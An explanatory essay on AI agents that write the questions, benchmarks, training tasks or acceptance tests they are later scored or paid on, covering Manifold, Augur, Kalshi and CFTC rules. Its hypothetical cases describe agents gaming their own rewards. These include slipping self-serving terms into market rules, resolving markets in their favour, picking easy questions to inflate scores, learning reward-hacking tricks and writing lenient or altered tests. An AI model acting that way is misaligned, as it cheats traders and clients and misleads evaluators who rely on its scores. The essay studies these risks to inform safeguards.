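# When AI agents write the questions they will later be scored or paid on

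## Who writes, who answers and who judges

AI systems now write many of the questions that people use to test, train and pay AI systems. Sometimes the same system writes a question and answers it for a score or money. The question may be a prediction market question, a benchmark item (part of a standard test for AI models), a training task, or the test that decides whether paid work is complete. In each case, an agent that controls the question has some control over its own reward, and can use it to increase that reward without doing better work.

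An AI agent that writes a market's question can profit from knowing the terms better than other traders do, even if it knows no more about the subject. Suppose an agent opens a market on Manifold, a prediction-market website where anyone can open a market on any question and bet in a play currency called mana (M). The title is "Will Acme release its new model by 31 December?", but the description says that a preview for invited testers counts as a release. Other traders read only the title, assume it means a public launch, and bet the price down. The agent has read Acme's announcement of a December preview, so it buys 300 YES shares at an average price of M0.40, for M120. Acme sends out its invitations on 20 December, the public launch slips to February, and the market settles YES. The agent collects M300, a profit of M180 before the M50 it paid to open the market. If the description had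 required a public launch, the same purchase would have lost M120.

Software can already take every step in this story. Manifold permits bots, and its programming interface has commands for opening a market, betting on it and resolving it. By default, a market's creator resolves it using their own judgment, and moderators step in only in exceptional cases. So the agent could also have ruled that Acme's invitations counted.

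### Author, actor and judge

The agent in this story holds three roles that usually belong to different parties. The author writes the question, including the rule for deciding its answer. The actor answers the question, trades on it or does the task, and earns the score or the pay. The judge decides the answer or the score, and may be an exchange, a vote, a model or a program. Question-authoring power is the author's control over which question is asked, how it is worded and what will count as its answer. This power matters most when the author is also the actor.

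| Setting | Author | Actor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | The exchange, or on Manifold any user | Traders | The exchange, a vote, or the market's creator |
| Benchmark | Researchers, or a model | The model under test | A program that compares answers with a key, or a model that grades them |
| Reinforcement learning on self-written tasks | The proposer, a model that writes tasks | The solver, a model that attempts them | A program that checks solutions, or a model |
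| Paid work with an acceptance test | The client, or the agent itself | The agent | The test, and whoever accepts its result |

AI is starting to write, answer and judge questions on prediction markets. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reported that the investing app Public will let its customers' agents trade on real-world events, which puts the agents in the answering role. Meta has planned an app in which people bet play money on questions that its AI both writes and judges, according to NPR's *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show*. Its Llama model would write the questions from trending topics. On Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange, a system called UMA settles disputes by vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports a test of five language models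 as substitutes for that vote, using 259 disputed markets.

Some projects use AI agents at every stage of a prediction market. Olas, a crypto project, runs one type of agent that creates markets, another that trades on them and a third that closes them. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) reports over 13 million transactions in this agent economy. ETHGlobal's *AgentMarket*, a prototype on a test network, also has separate agents for creating markets, betting on them and resolving them. Chainlink's *AgentBet* calls Google's Gemini model every six hours to create new markets for AI agents to trade. Giving each role to a separate program offers some protection, but less than it seems to, because two agents that run on the same model may read an ambiguous sentence the same way, and two with the same owner may share a profit.

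### What a contract pays

A yes/no contract pays $1 if the question settles YES and nothing if it settles NO. A trader who thinks the chance of YES is *q* expects the contract to pay *q* dollars on average, so buying it at price *p* has an expected gain of *q* − *p*. In Manifold's example, a share costs $0.50 and the true chance is 60%, so the buyer expects to gain $0.10. Traders push the price up by buying when they think it is too low, and push it down when they think it is too high. The price ends up near their combined estimate, which is why people read a price of 40 cents as a probability of 40%.

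Strictly speaking, a contract's price is the probability of a decision, because the contract pays on the settlement, and a judge settles it by applying a written rule to what happened. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a benchmark that replays past markets for trading agents, lists settlement risk alongside fees among the things that determine a trader's results. In the Acme market, the other traders were estimating the chance of a public launch, while the agent based its price on the rule's sentence about invited testers.

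Forecasters use the term "resolution criteria" for the written rule that sets out which events or evidence settle a question, and how. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on the ranking of AI models with criteria too loose to allow a forecast. Public leaderboards can disagree on a given day, so the outcome depended on which one the market's operator consulted. The researchers dropped the market from their experiment. They attributed such gaps to the novelty of prediction markets and expected them to fade as the venues mature. That is plausible where the cause is inexperience, but an author who has money on the answer has less reason to close the gap.

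### What a forecast scores

Many forecasters, and most AI models under evaluation, receive a score instead of a payout. The usual one is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average it over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

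If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score works out as

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

The part (*f* − *q*)² is the forecaster's error. It vanishes only when *f* equals *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses Polymarket questions to compare ways of organising teams of language models, relies on the property to separate accuracy from strategic behaviour. (It also calls Polymarket's outcomes independent of any judge, which is hard to square with 259 disputed markets.)

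But the guarantee assumes that someone else has fixed the question. The part *q*(1 − *q*) depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 99% chance. A forecaster that chooses its own questions can therefore improve its average score by choosing easy ones, even if all its forecasts are honest.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports how several models scored on 1,499 questions about late 2025 that AI agents had written. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved YES, so a forecaster who answered 29% every time would have scored roughly 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study, improved on that by less than 0.08. A modest change in the mix of easy and hard questions could move a score by as much.

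### Items, rewards and finished jobs

A benchmark consists of items, each with a question and a label, which is the answer that counts as correct. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels. The label serves the same purpose as a market's resolution criteria. If a label is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and only a model that makes the same mistake as the labeller gets the point.

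Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model, whereas a benchmark normally only measures it. In a common version, the model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass, and a pass earns 1. The average is 0.25, so each pass is weighted +0.75 and each failure −0.25. A trick that passes the checker without solving the task gets the same weight as a sound solution, so over many rounds the model can learn to use the trick more often, just as it would learn a skill. In self-play training, the proposer usually earns rewards too, so training changes how it writes tasks in the same way.

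In paid work, an acceptance test determines whether the job counts as done. A client who hires a coding agent to repair a login page might supply tests that the page must pass, or might only describe the fault and leave the agent to write the tests, run them and report success. The program that runs the tests gains nothing from the result, but in the second case it applies tests that the agent wrote.

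### Why models write the questions

Cost is a large part of the reason for having AI write and judge the questions. Meta opened an earlier forecasting app in 2020 and closed it two years later because of the operational cost of curating questions by hand, according to internal documents obtained by NPR. Judging by hand is also slow. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to resolve a sample of their questions, and each one took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

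Evaluators cannot easily use fewer questions. If an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%, their expected Brier scores differ by (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01, by the formula above. On any single question, chance moves the difference between their scores by about 0.09 in either direction. Evaluators therefore need more than 300 independent questions of this kind to clearly distinguish the better forecaster's lead from chance.

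Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *SILENCER* that models saturate new benchmarks ever faster, meaning that scores cluster near the top and no longer distinguish the models. Human annotation is too expensive to keep pace, and users also want tests fitted to their own applications. As models overtake people at a task, people run short of questions that are hard enough.

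Self-play needs the most new tasks, because the solver learns only from tasks it sometimes gets right. Training compares each attempt's score with the average for that task, so if all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the solver learns nothing. As it improves, it runs out of tasks it can learn from. Someone has to keep writing new ones at the right difficulty, and a model can do that around the clock.

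### Three routes to an unearned reward

Knowing that an agent gained from a question it wrote isn't enough to tell how the gain came about. The sentence about invited testers could have ended up in the Acme market in three different ways.

It could be deliberate manipulation, meaning the agent writes the sentence to help it get the payout. Evidence for this would be a plan in the agent's reasoning, or wording that becomes stricter when the agent has no bet on the outcome.

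Loose market descriptions could be a form of exploitation that the agent learned from reward. Suppose its developers trained it on its trading profits in markets it had opened itself. If loose descriptions happened to earn more, training would have made them more common. The finished agent may write one without planning to mislead anybody, much as a person can pick up a sales patter without thinking about why it works. If this is the explanation, the habit should grow as training goes on and fade if the developers stop rewarding it.

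It could also be bias without any motive. Perhaps the agent takes "release" to include previews. It writes that reading into the description, later forecasts with the same reading in mind, and beats traders who understood the word differently. Yuan and colleagues measured something close to this in benchmarks. They had seven models write tests and then take them, and on average a model did better on its own test, relative to the other models, than on a test written by people. The largest cause was that a model would label an item wrongly and then give the same wrong answer when taking the test, though nothing in the experiment rewarded it for doing so.

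The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A rule against self-dealing addresses an agent scheming for a payout, but it may do little about a habit learned in training, which calls for a different reward. Neither remedy will necessarily correct an honest misreading that the author and the actor share, so someone else has to write the question or check the answer.

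## What control over a question gives its author

An author can affect its own reward in four ways: selection (choosing which questions to ask), framing (choosing the wording and answer options), ambiguity (leaving the rule for deciding the answer open to more than one reading), and resolution (deciding the answer). An author may use several of these at once, but each increases its reward under different conditions.

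### Selection

Suppose an evaluator ranks forecasting agents by their average Brier score and lets them write their own questions. One agent is perfectly calibrated, so of the events it puts at 95%, exactly 95% happen. If it writes only questions of that kind, it can expect a score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If it writes only questions with a 60% chance, it can expect 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about five times as bad, though it forecasts equally well. The agent can also improve its expected score without changing the subject of a question, by moving the deadline. Acme may have a 60% chance of releasing its model by 31 December and a 95% chance of releasing it by the same date a year later.

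Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out how selective a forecaster should be on sites that let people pick their questions. A forecaster with an average score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose chance lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that chance exactly. With an average of 0.0475, they should skip everything between 5% and 95%. A forecast of 60%, for example, would worsen that average whatever the outcome, because it scores 0.16 even if the event happens.

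An obvious fix is to compare each forecast with the crowd's. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes how ForecastBench, a leaderboard for AI forecasters, adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price, so an easy question earns nothing extra unless the forecaster beats the market. But forecasters can still gain by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants the best average margin over the crowd should answer only where they expect to beat it by more than their average so far. An agent that writes its own questions could look for topics that the crowd misjudges. And if it has only just written a question, there may be no crowd forecast to compare with its own.

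The choice of questions can also decide who wins when everyone answers the same ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the even-chance questions, and averages 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but lowers its score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and wins with an average of about 0.1. With 90 rare events and 10 even-chance questions, the first forecaster wins instead, averaging 0.025 to the second's 0.058 or so. An author that knows its own strengths can therefore choose a mix of questions that favors it.

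An author who selects questions unevenly can make a well-informed rival look worse than someone who knows nothing. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds, gives the mathematics. Suppose events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and a forecaster who knows only this answers 20%. If the author picks worlds so that the true chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecaster's expected error is 1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)², or about 0.17. (Error here means the (*f* − *q*)² part of the Brier score, where *f* is the forecast and *q* is the true chance.) Someone who answers 50% every time has an expected error of 1/12, or about 0.08. Honest selection need not do this much harm; in the benchmark, correcting for uneven selection within a set of questions moved the models' average error only from 0.141 to 0.143.

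### Framing

Economists study control over the options as agenda setting. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a vote on a public budget. Only one party, the agenda setter, may make a proposal, and voters either accept it or get a fallback fixed in advance by law. The setter wants the largest budget it can get.

An agent that charges by the hour can be in the same position. Suppose its client wants 40 hours of work on a website and minds an hour too many as much as an hour too few. The agent asks the client to approve 80 hours or leave the site as it is. The client will accept any offer up to 80 hours, because 80 is 40 too many and no work is 40 too few. If the client could get 30 hours of work from someone else instead, they would refuse anything above 50. If they could get all 40 elsewhere, the agent couldn't get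 any extra hours approved.

The exact figures depend on the client's symmetrical preferences, which Romer and Rosenthal do not assume. They show more generally that when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can get passed, and may increase it. Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may impose some tax without a vote, because the setter can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

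An agent that writes an approval question may have more power than this, because it may also describe what will happen if the client refuses, and it may be able to ask again. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, provided that voters' preferences meet a certain condition, as they do when the vote is about dividing a sum of money. The client's best defence is a counter-offer. Asking for 40 hours would defeat the 80-hour proposal, but an approval screen with only two buttons doesn't allow it.

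The wording of a market's rules can also change the question behind a familiar title. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) compares two markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi, a US exchange, settles its market with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature often differs. Both rules are clear, but a trader who reads only the titles, as the other traders in the Acme market did, will think both markets are on the same question.

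### Ambiguity

An ambiguous rule leaves room for doubt even after a careful reading. Suppose the Acme description had used the word "release" without mentioning previews, and everyone now knows Acme will launch a preview in December but not a public version. Traders only have to forecast whether the judge will count the preview as a release. They think both readings are equally likely, so a YES share costs $0.50. The author has privately learned that this judge counts previews as releases, so it buys YES shares at $0.50 and collects $1 for each.

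An author who neither knows how the judge will read the rule nor can sway the judge gains nothing on average from a vague question, and has usually paid a fee to open the market. Vagueness makes the ruling harder to predict, but it doesn't by itself create a gap between the price and the author's best estimate of the chance of YES. Influence over the judge can create that gap just as knowledge can. If the author's arguments in a dispute raise the chance of YES from 50% to 70%, a share that cost $0.50 is worth $0.70.

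This assumes that the other traders have noticed the vagueness. If they think "release" can only mean a public launch, they may sell YES shares for $0.05. An author who knows that the judge could go either way can then buy a share worth $0.50 for $0.05, without knowing which reading will win. Rules for unclear markets can also give the author an advantage. If the rules pay $0.50 on every share when the judge declares a market invalid, an author who expects that ruling can buy whichever side is selling below $0.50. Market creators did this on Augur, an early blockchain prediction market.

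Knowing that a question is unreliable also helps a forecaster score better. Paleka and colleagues show that if some recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster can improve its logarithmic score, another common measure, by keeping its forecasts away from 0% and 100%. An author that knows how often its questions get a wrong answer also knows how far from those extremes to keep its forecasts.

Some of this is measurable from the text alone. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) gives a contract one point each for an explicit source, a date, and a number or similar anchor, and subtracts a penalty for phrases such as "credible reporting".

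### Resolution

An agent that both writes and judges a question can trade first and choose the interpretation later, so it doesn't have to predict how the question will be interpreted. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* excluded a Kalshi market on AI rankings whose rule specified the time of the ranking to the minute but not which leaderboard to use. The judge of such a market could choose the leaderboard after trading.

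Suppose two leaderboards disagree, and the person who chooses which one settles the market also bets on it. That person can buy the cheaper side and then choose the leaderboard that makes it win. A YES share and a NO share together cost about $1, so the cheaper one costs at most about $0.50. A winning share pays $1, so the profit is at least about $0.50 a share before fees, as long as the purchase doesn't move the price much.

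An agent that judges a question it has bet on can most easily rule in its own favor when either ruling would look reasonable. If the rule is clear, a self-interested judge has to give a false answer to profit, and other traders can point to the text. Traders may also stay away once they know the judge has a stake, which leaves less money to win. A benchmark has no such protection against self-bias, the extra score a model gets on a benchmark it generated.

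### Similar problems with other causes

An agent can also get an unearned reward from a question it had no part in writing. One test is to imagine that a disinterested stranger wrote the question, the rule and the answer key. If the agent would still have its advantage, the advantage doesn't come from question-authoring power.

Outcome manipulation, which means changing the event itself, usually doesn't require any control over the question. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts that pay out if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window higher than it began. Soon after the contracts launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The price then partly reversed, which suggests that traders were pushing it rather than acting on news. In the windows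 with the most lopsided late trading, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the push ran against it, compared with 1% in normal windows.

The contract's settlement rule made the push cheap, though nobody suggests that these traders wrote the contract. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the result only a sixth as much. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared. The 921 wallets that Dai and colleagues had identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers picked those wallets for their earlier profits, but that selection doesn't explain the fall in late trading. If a trader had written the original rule in order to push the price, the case would involve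 both question-authoring power and outcome manipulation.

Personal questions are another borderline case. Paleka and colleagues mention "Will I go to the gym today?" as an example from Manifold. The question's author can then decide the answer by going or staying at home. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models such situations as a two-stage game, in which players can first trade and then take actions that determine the outcome.

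Insider trading depends on private knowledge of the event, whoever wrote the question. In April 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against a Special Forces soldier for thirteen Polymarket trades made before the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) puts the profit at about $410,000. But someone who knows a raid is coming may not know whether it will count as an invasion. Of eleven contracts related to the operation, seven settled YES, and four settled NO because of missed deadlines or strict criteria.

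In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) found ambiguous terms such as "strike" and "custody" in 14 of 32 markets from publicly documented insider cases. This shows how often ambiguity and insider trading occur together in known cases, but without a comparison group it doesn't show that ambiguity attracts insiders. Insider trading is hardest to separate from the use of an author's power over the question when the private knowledge is about the judge. A friend of the judge who trades on knowing how the judge will read "custody" is using inside information. An author who chose the word because they knew how the judge would read it is also using their power over the question.

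Tampering means altering a test that someone else has set. An agent that deletes a failing check from its client's test file is tampering, while an agent that writes a lenient check is using its power as author. The distinction is less clear when an agent asked to update the client's tests for a new design also loosens a check that the new design didn't affect. The agent had permission to rewrite the tests, though presumably not to make them easier.

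Test data can leak into a model's training data no matter who wrote the items, and the model can then score well from memory. Paleka and colleagues describe a borderline case in which the question itself gives away the answer. Some researchers test models on past events by turning old news into forecasting questions. One such question was about a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on yes/no questions from the same dataset. The question writers chose what to ask knowing what had happened, and a model could learn to exploit the resulting pattern.

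A model that grades answers may prefer the ones that resemble its own. This bias is in the grader, so using a different grader should remove it. The bias is harder to classify if the model also writes the grading guide. If the guide awards points for opening with a summary, and the model always does this, its answers will score well even with an impartial grader. The evaluators would then need someone else to write the guide.

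### Does manipulation require intent?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can manipulate another person without meaning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes several positions. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. On Baron's weaker definition, the manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of any intent to manipulate.

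An author's intent seems to matter when wording a question. Every question needs some wording, but that doesn't excuse choosing one in order to mislead. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses the example of a crowded subway train against a similar argument, that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because every choice needs some framing. Passengers on the train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival misses an interview.

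Other accounts of manipulation don't require intent. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person, so people can manipulate unintentionally. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) explicitly leaves intent out of its definition for AI systems. One practical reason to do so is that, according to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), people generally think AI systems lack intentions, so an account that relies on intentional trickery can't easily cover manipulation that emerges from an automated system. But a definition without intent may be too broad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the one in *Alignment of Language Agents* might cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

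Both sides would call it manipulation if the Acme agent secretly planned to mislead other traders. They disagree about an agent that writes loose descriptions only because training rewarded them. Susser's definition does not count this as manipulation, but Baron's might if the agent was pursuing a profit with no regard for how it made one. The case for manipulation is weaker still if the agent honestly misunderstood "release", though a negligence account might cover this if the agent took no care to be clear.

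Anyone who keeps intent in the definition needs a way to detect it in a machine. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One approach they discuss is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. With the Acme agent, researchers could switch its bet from YES to NO and check whether its definition of "release" changes to match. Even a matching change might not show intent, because training could have taught the agent to fit its wording to its bets without any planning.

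An exchange doesn't need to resolve this before it acts, since the other traders lose the same money either way.

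## Market creators who bet on their own markets

Platforms differ on whether the person who writes a market's rules may also bet on it. Augur, which opened on the Ethereum blockchain in July 2018, let anyone write a market and trade on it. A ban would have been hard to enforce, because one person can hold any number of anonymous accounts. Manifold also lets creators bet on their own markets, though many promise not to when the answer will depend on their own judgment. Polymarket's staff write its questions, sometimes from users' suggestions. US exchanges such as Kalshi write their own contracts, and federal regulations require them to bar their employees from trading those contracts, with few exceptions. But a firm with the same owner as the exchange may trade there, and Kalshi has one, Kalshi Trading.

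### Augur's invalid markets

The creator of an Augur market wrote the question, set an end time and named the person who would first report the result. Creators could name themselves. Holders of Augur's token, REP, could dispute that report by staking tokens against it. If a question was so flawed that no answer was right, the reporters were supposed to rule it Invalid. Under the rules in Augur's white paper, every outcome then received the same payout. In a yes/no market, where a winning share normally paid 1 ether (ETH), each YES or NO share paid 0.50 ETH.

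Splitting the payout evenly when a market is ruled Invalid overpays anyone who holds the unlikely outcome. Suppose a creator asks whether ether will be above some remote price at the end of 31 March, New York time, but sets the market's end time to midnight UTC, four hours too early. The title looks ordinary and traders think YES is very unlikely, so the creator can buy YES shares at 0.10 ETH. The market ends before the price in question can be known, so the reporters rule it Invalid. The creator receives 0.50 ETH for each share, a gain of 0.40. The traders who bought NO at 0.90 lose 0.40 a share, even though they may well have been right about the price of ether.

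Creators profited from flawed markets in this way in 2018 and 2019, and mismatched end times were a common flaw. They didn't need to be confident that the market would be ruled Invalid. If the chance of an Invalid ruling is *v*, and YES has a 5% chance otherwise, a YES share is worth 0.5*v* + 0.05(1 − *v*) on average, which exceeds the price of 0.10 once *v* is above about 11%.

Honest reporters could not prevent the scheme, because it worked only if they followed the rules. A flawed question does not prove that its creator planned to exploit it, since people mix up time zones by accident, and a creator who spotted the mistake later could buy the long shot just as profitably. A series of similar flaws, each with a matching purchase by the creator, would be better evidence of a plan. Augur's trades were public, but a careful creator could hide these purchases by using a second account.

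Augur's safeguard was the validity bond, a deposit that the creator lost if the market turned out Invalid. In the white paper, the bond started at 0.01 ETH, a fortieth of the gain on a single share in the example. A formula then adjusted it every week, aiming for no more than 1% of markets to be Invalid. If 10% were Invalid, the bond rose by about 9% a week and would have taken about 42 weeks to reach 0.40 ETH. Even with a faster formula, deterring creators would have been hard, because the bond didn't depend on how much they bet. A creator with 100 shares gained 40 ETH, and few honest people would risk a deposit that large to ask a question.

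In July 2020 Augur's second version made Invalid a third outcome that people could buy and sell. After an Invalid ruling, Invalid shares collected the full payout and the others got nothing, so a creator who tried the old trick lost the whole 0.10. A creator could still buy Invalid shares at, for example, 0.05 and make 0.95 on each. But buying them raised their public price, which Augur's trading interface used to hide suspect markets. Traders could also insure themselves by buying NO at 0.90 and Invalid at 0.05, which together paid 1 if the market resolved to either. Traders who bought only NO now lost 0.90 a share after an Invalid ruling, instead of 0.40.

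The second version never had a thorough test, because trading on Augur dwindled after the US election that November. That version did address the bond's main weakness, because its warning grew stronger as the creator bet more.

Manifold has a simpler remedy. If a market resolves "N/A", the site cancels the trades and returns the mana, so a long shot bought at 0.10 brings back 0.10. This removes the profit from a flawed question, but a creator who also resolves the market can keep the winnings when the bet is right and cancel the market when it is wrong. Polymarket still splits the payout evenly in some cases, such as certain cancelled matches. A long shot can profit from that split, as on Augur, but Polymarket's traders don't write the questions.

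### Exchanges that certify their own contracts

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi and similar exchanges. An exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's prior approval by self-certifying it, which means filing the contract's terms and a statement that they comply with the law by the business day before trading opens. The main legal standard is Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act, which forbids exchanges from listing contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". Under the CFTC's long-standing guidance on that principle, settlement data should also be reliable, public and timely.

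The exchange writes the questions and often judges how they resolve. It earns trading fees whichever side wins, so it has more reason to choose popular questions than to favour one answer. Clear wording helps it avoid disputes, but careful drafting takes time, and exchanges list many contracts.

In March 2026 CFTC staff cautioned exchanges that overly broad contract specifications, particularly for sports, could make it hard to comply with the regulations, according to the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. In August they complained about a growing number of deficient filings for incentive programmes, which pay firms to trade, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026). The August complaint wasn't about the wording of contracts, but it shows that an exchange's certificate doesn't guarantee careful work.

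The CFTC also has few people to check contracts. Randall (2026) reported in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'* that the agency had approved 12 new exchanges since January 2025 and that, according to a former director, its enforcement division had fewer than 100 people. US prediction markets already listed more than 1,600 event contracts by 2025. If exchanges use AI to draft contracts, they could list many more without hiring anyone to read them.

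Exchanges do much of the policing of traders. In February 2026 the CFTC drew attention to two disciplinary cases that Kalshi had brought over fraud and misuse of nonpublic information (Willkie, *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory*, 2026). Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* reports that some prediction markets go further than the law on manipulation and prohibit people from trading on an event they can influence, whether or not they use that influence. That rule wouldn't necessarily cover a drafter who has no influence over the event but knows how the exchange will read a clause. The ban on employee trading fills that gap, unless the employee trades through a friend.

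Exchanges will soon have more information for catching such trades. A final CFTC rule requires them to collect data on traders' identities and moves event contracts to the futures reporting system from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Identity data would also help an exchange link a trading bot to its owner, which Augur couldn't do.

### Markets on what someone will say

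Even a precisely worded question is easy to manipulate if one person can decide the answer without losing anything. On 30 October 2025, at the end of Coinbase's quarterly earnings call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say, then recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". People on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on the call's wording. Armstrong later said he did it spontaneously after a colleague posted a link in a chat.

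There was no sign that Armstrong had bet. He changed the outcome without having written the questions. But the exchanges' choice of question made this possible, because he could see from their list exactly which words to say, and saying them took a few seconds. A question writer who had seen a draft of the speech could have chosen words to suit a bet.

In the CFTC's first settled case of manipulation in a prediction market, the trader also controlled the conduct being bet on. George Santos, a former congressman, traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026, while posting misleading statements to move the price. In July he was ordered to give up $17,569.98 in profits and pay a penalty of $17,500, and he accepted a three-year ban from trading on CFTC-registered platforms. Because a trader who is caught returns the gains and pays about the same amount again,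 the financial penalty alone would deter a repeat only if the chance of getting caught were about 50% or more. The ban adds some deterrence, though less for someone who can open accounts under other names.

On 22 September 2026 the CFTC's staff issued an advisory on "mention markets", the trade's name for contracts on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person. The staff now presume such contracts are susceptible to manipulation, and an exchange that wants to list one has to show that its safeguards are adequate. According to Randall, the advisory makes the contracts harder to self-certify but does not ban them or create new legal duties.

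The staff will consider four things:

- whether legal or professional duties give the person a credible reason not to manipulate the result
- whether others could manipulate it by putting pressure on that person
- whether the conduct is independently verifiable and open to public scrutiny
- whether the exchange has surveillance and limits on positions designed for the particular contract

The Coinbase market would do fairly well on two of these factors, since a chief executive has duties to shareholders and anyone could listen to the call. Yet neither stopped Armstrong from reading out the list. The second factor comes closer to describing what happened, although a link in a chat puts little pressure on anyone. A public setting makes it easy to verify that someone said a word, but it doesn't make the word any harder to say.

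An exchange could avoid much of the problem by asking, for example, whether Coinbase's staking revenue will exceed a certain sum instead of whether Armstrong will say "staking". The two questions partly overlap, but nobody can change the revenue by adding a sentence at the end of a call. Employees may still know the figure early, so insider trading remains a risk.

### The final rule of 4 December

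The advisory expresses the staff's view of an existing law, while the CFTC's final rule of 4 December 2026 amends the regulations. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step test. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves an activity listed in the Commodity Exchange Act: terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or conduct that is unlawful under federal or state law. If it does, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. Exchanges may not list a contract that fails the second step, and clearing houses may not accept it.

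At the second step, the CFTC will weigh benefits such as hedging against the risks of manipulation and inside information. It distinguishes broad sports results, which depend on a whole team and its opponents, from individual actions within a game, which are easier to manipulate. For example, a single player may be able to decide whether the first serve is a fault.

The test mainly concerns a contract's subject. An election contract with a vague rule for deciding who "won" might never reach the second step, and its vagueness would fall under Core Principle 3. But wording can also affect the first step. In its June proposal for the rule, the CFTC (2026) defined "gaming" and included a provision on when a contract "involves" a listed activity. An exchange that wants to offer bets on a war might instead offer contracts on shipping through a strait or the price of tanker insurance. Whether such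 a contract involves war depends partly on how far the CFTC looks beyond its wording.

Timing limits what a review can achieve. Under the final rule, a review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* pointed out that, under the June proposal, a contract could trade before the CFTC made a final ruling that it was contrary to the public interest. For a contract on a match next weekend, the decision could come long after settlement. It would still guide later contracts of the same kind, which helps when an exchange lists them every week but helps less against an author who constantly invents new kinds of question.

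### Trading firms that share an owner with the exchange

An exchange's employees may not trade its contracts, but the same company can still write a question and bet on it through an affiliated firm. The exchange may share in the affiliate's profits. *Vertical Integration Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains the CFTC's concern that this gives the exchange a reason to favour the affiliate and weakens its policing of the market. An exchange that writes and settles its own contracts could help the affiliate by telling it how to read an unclear clause.

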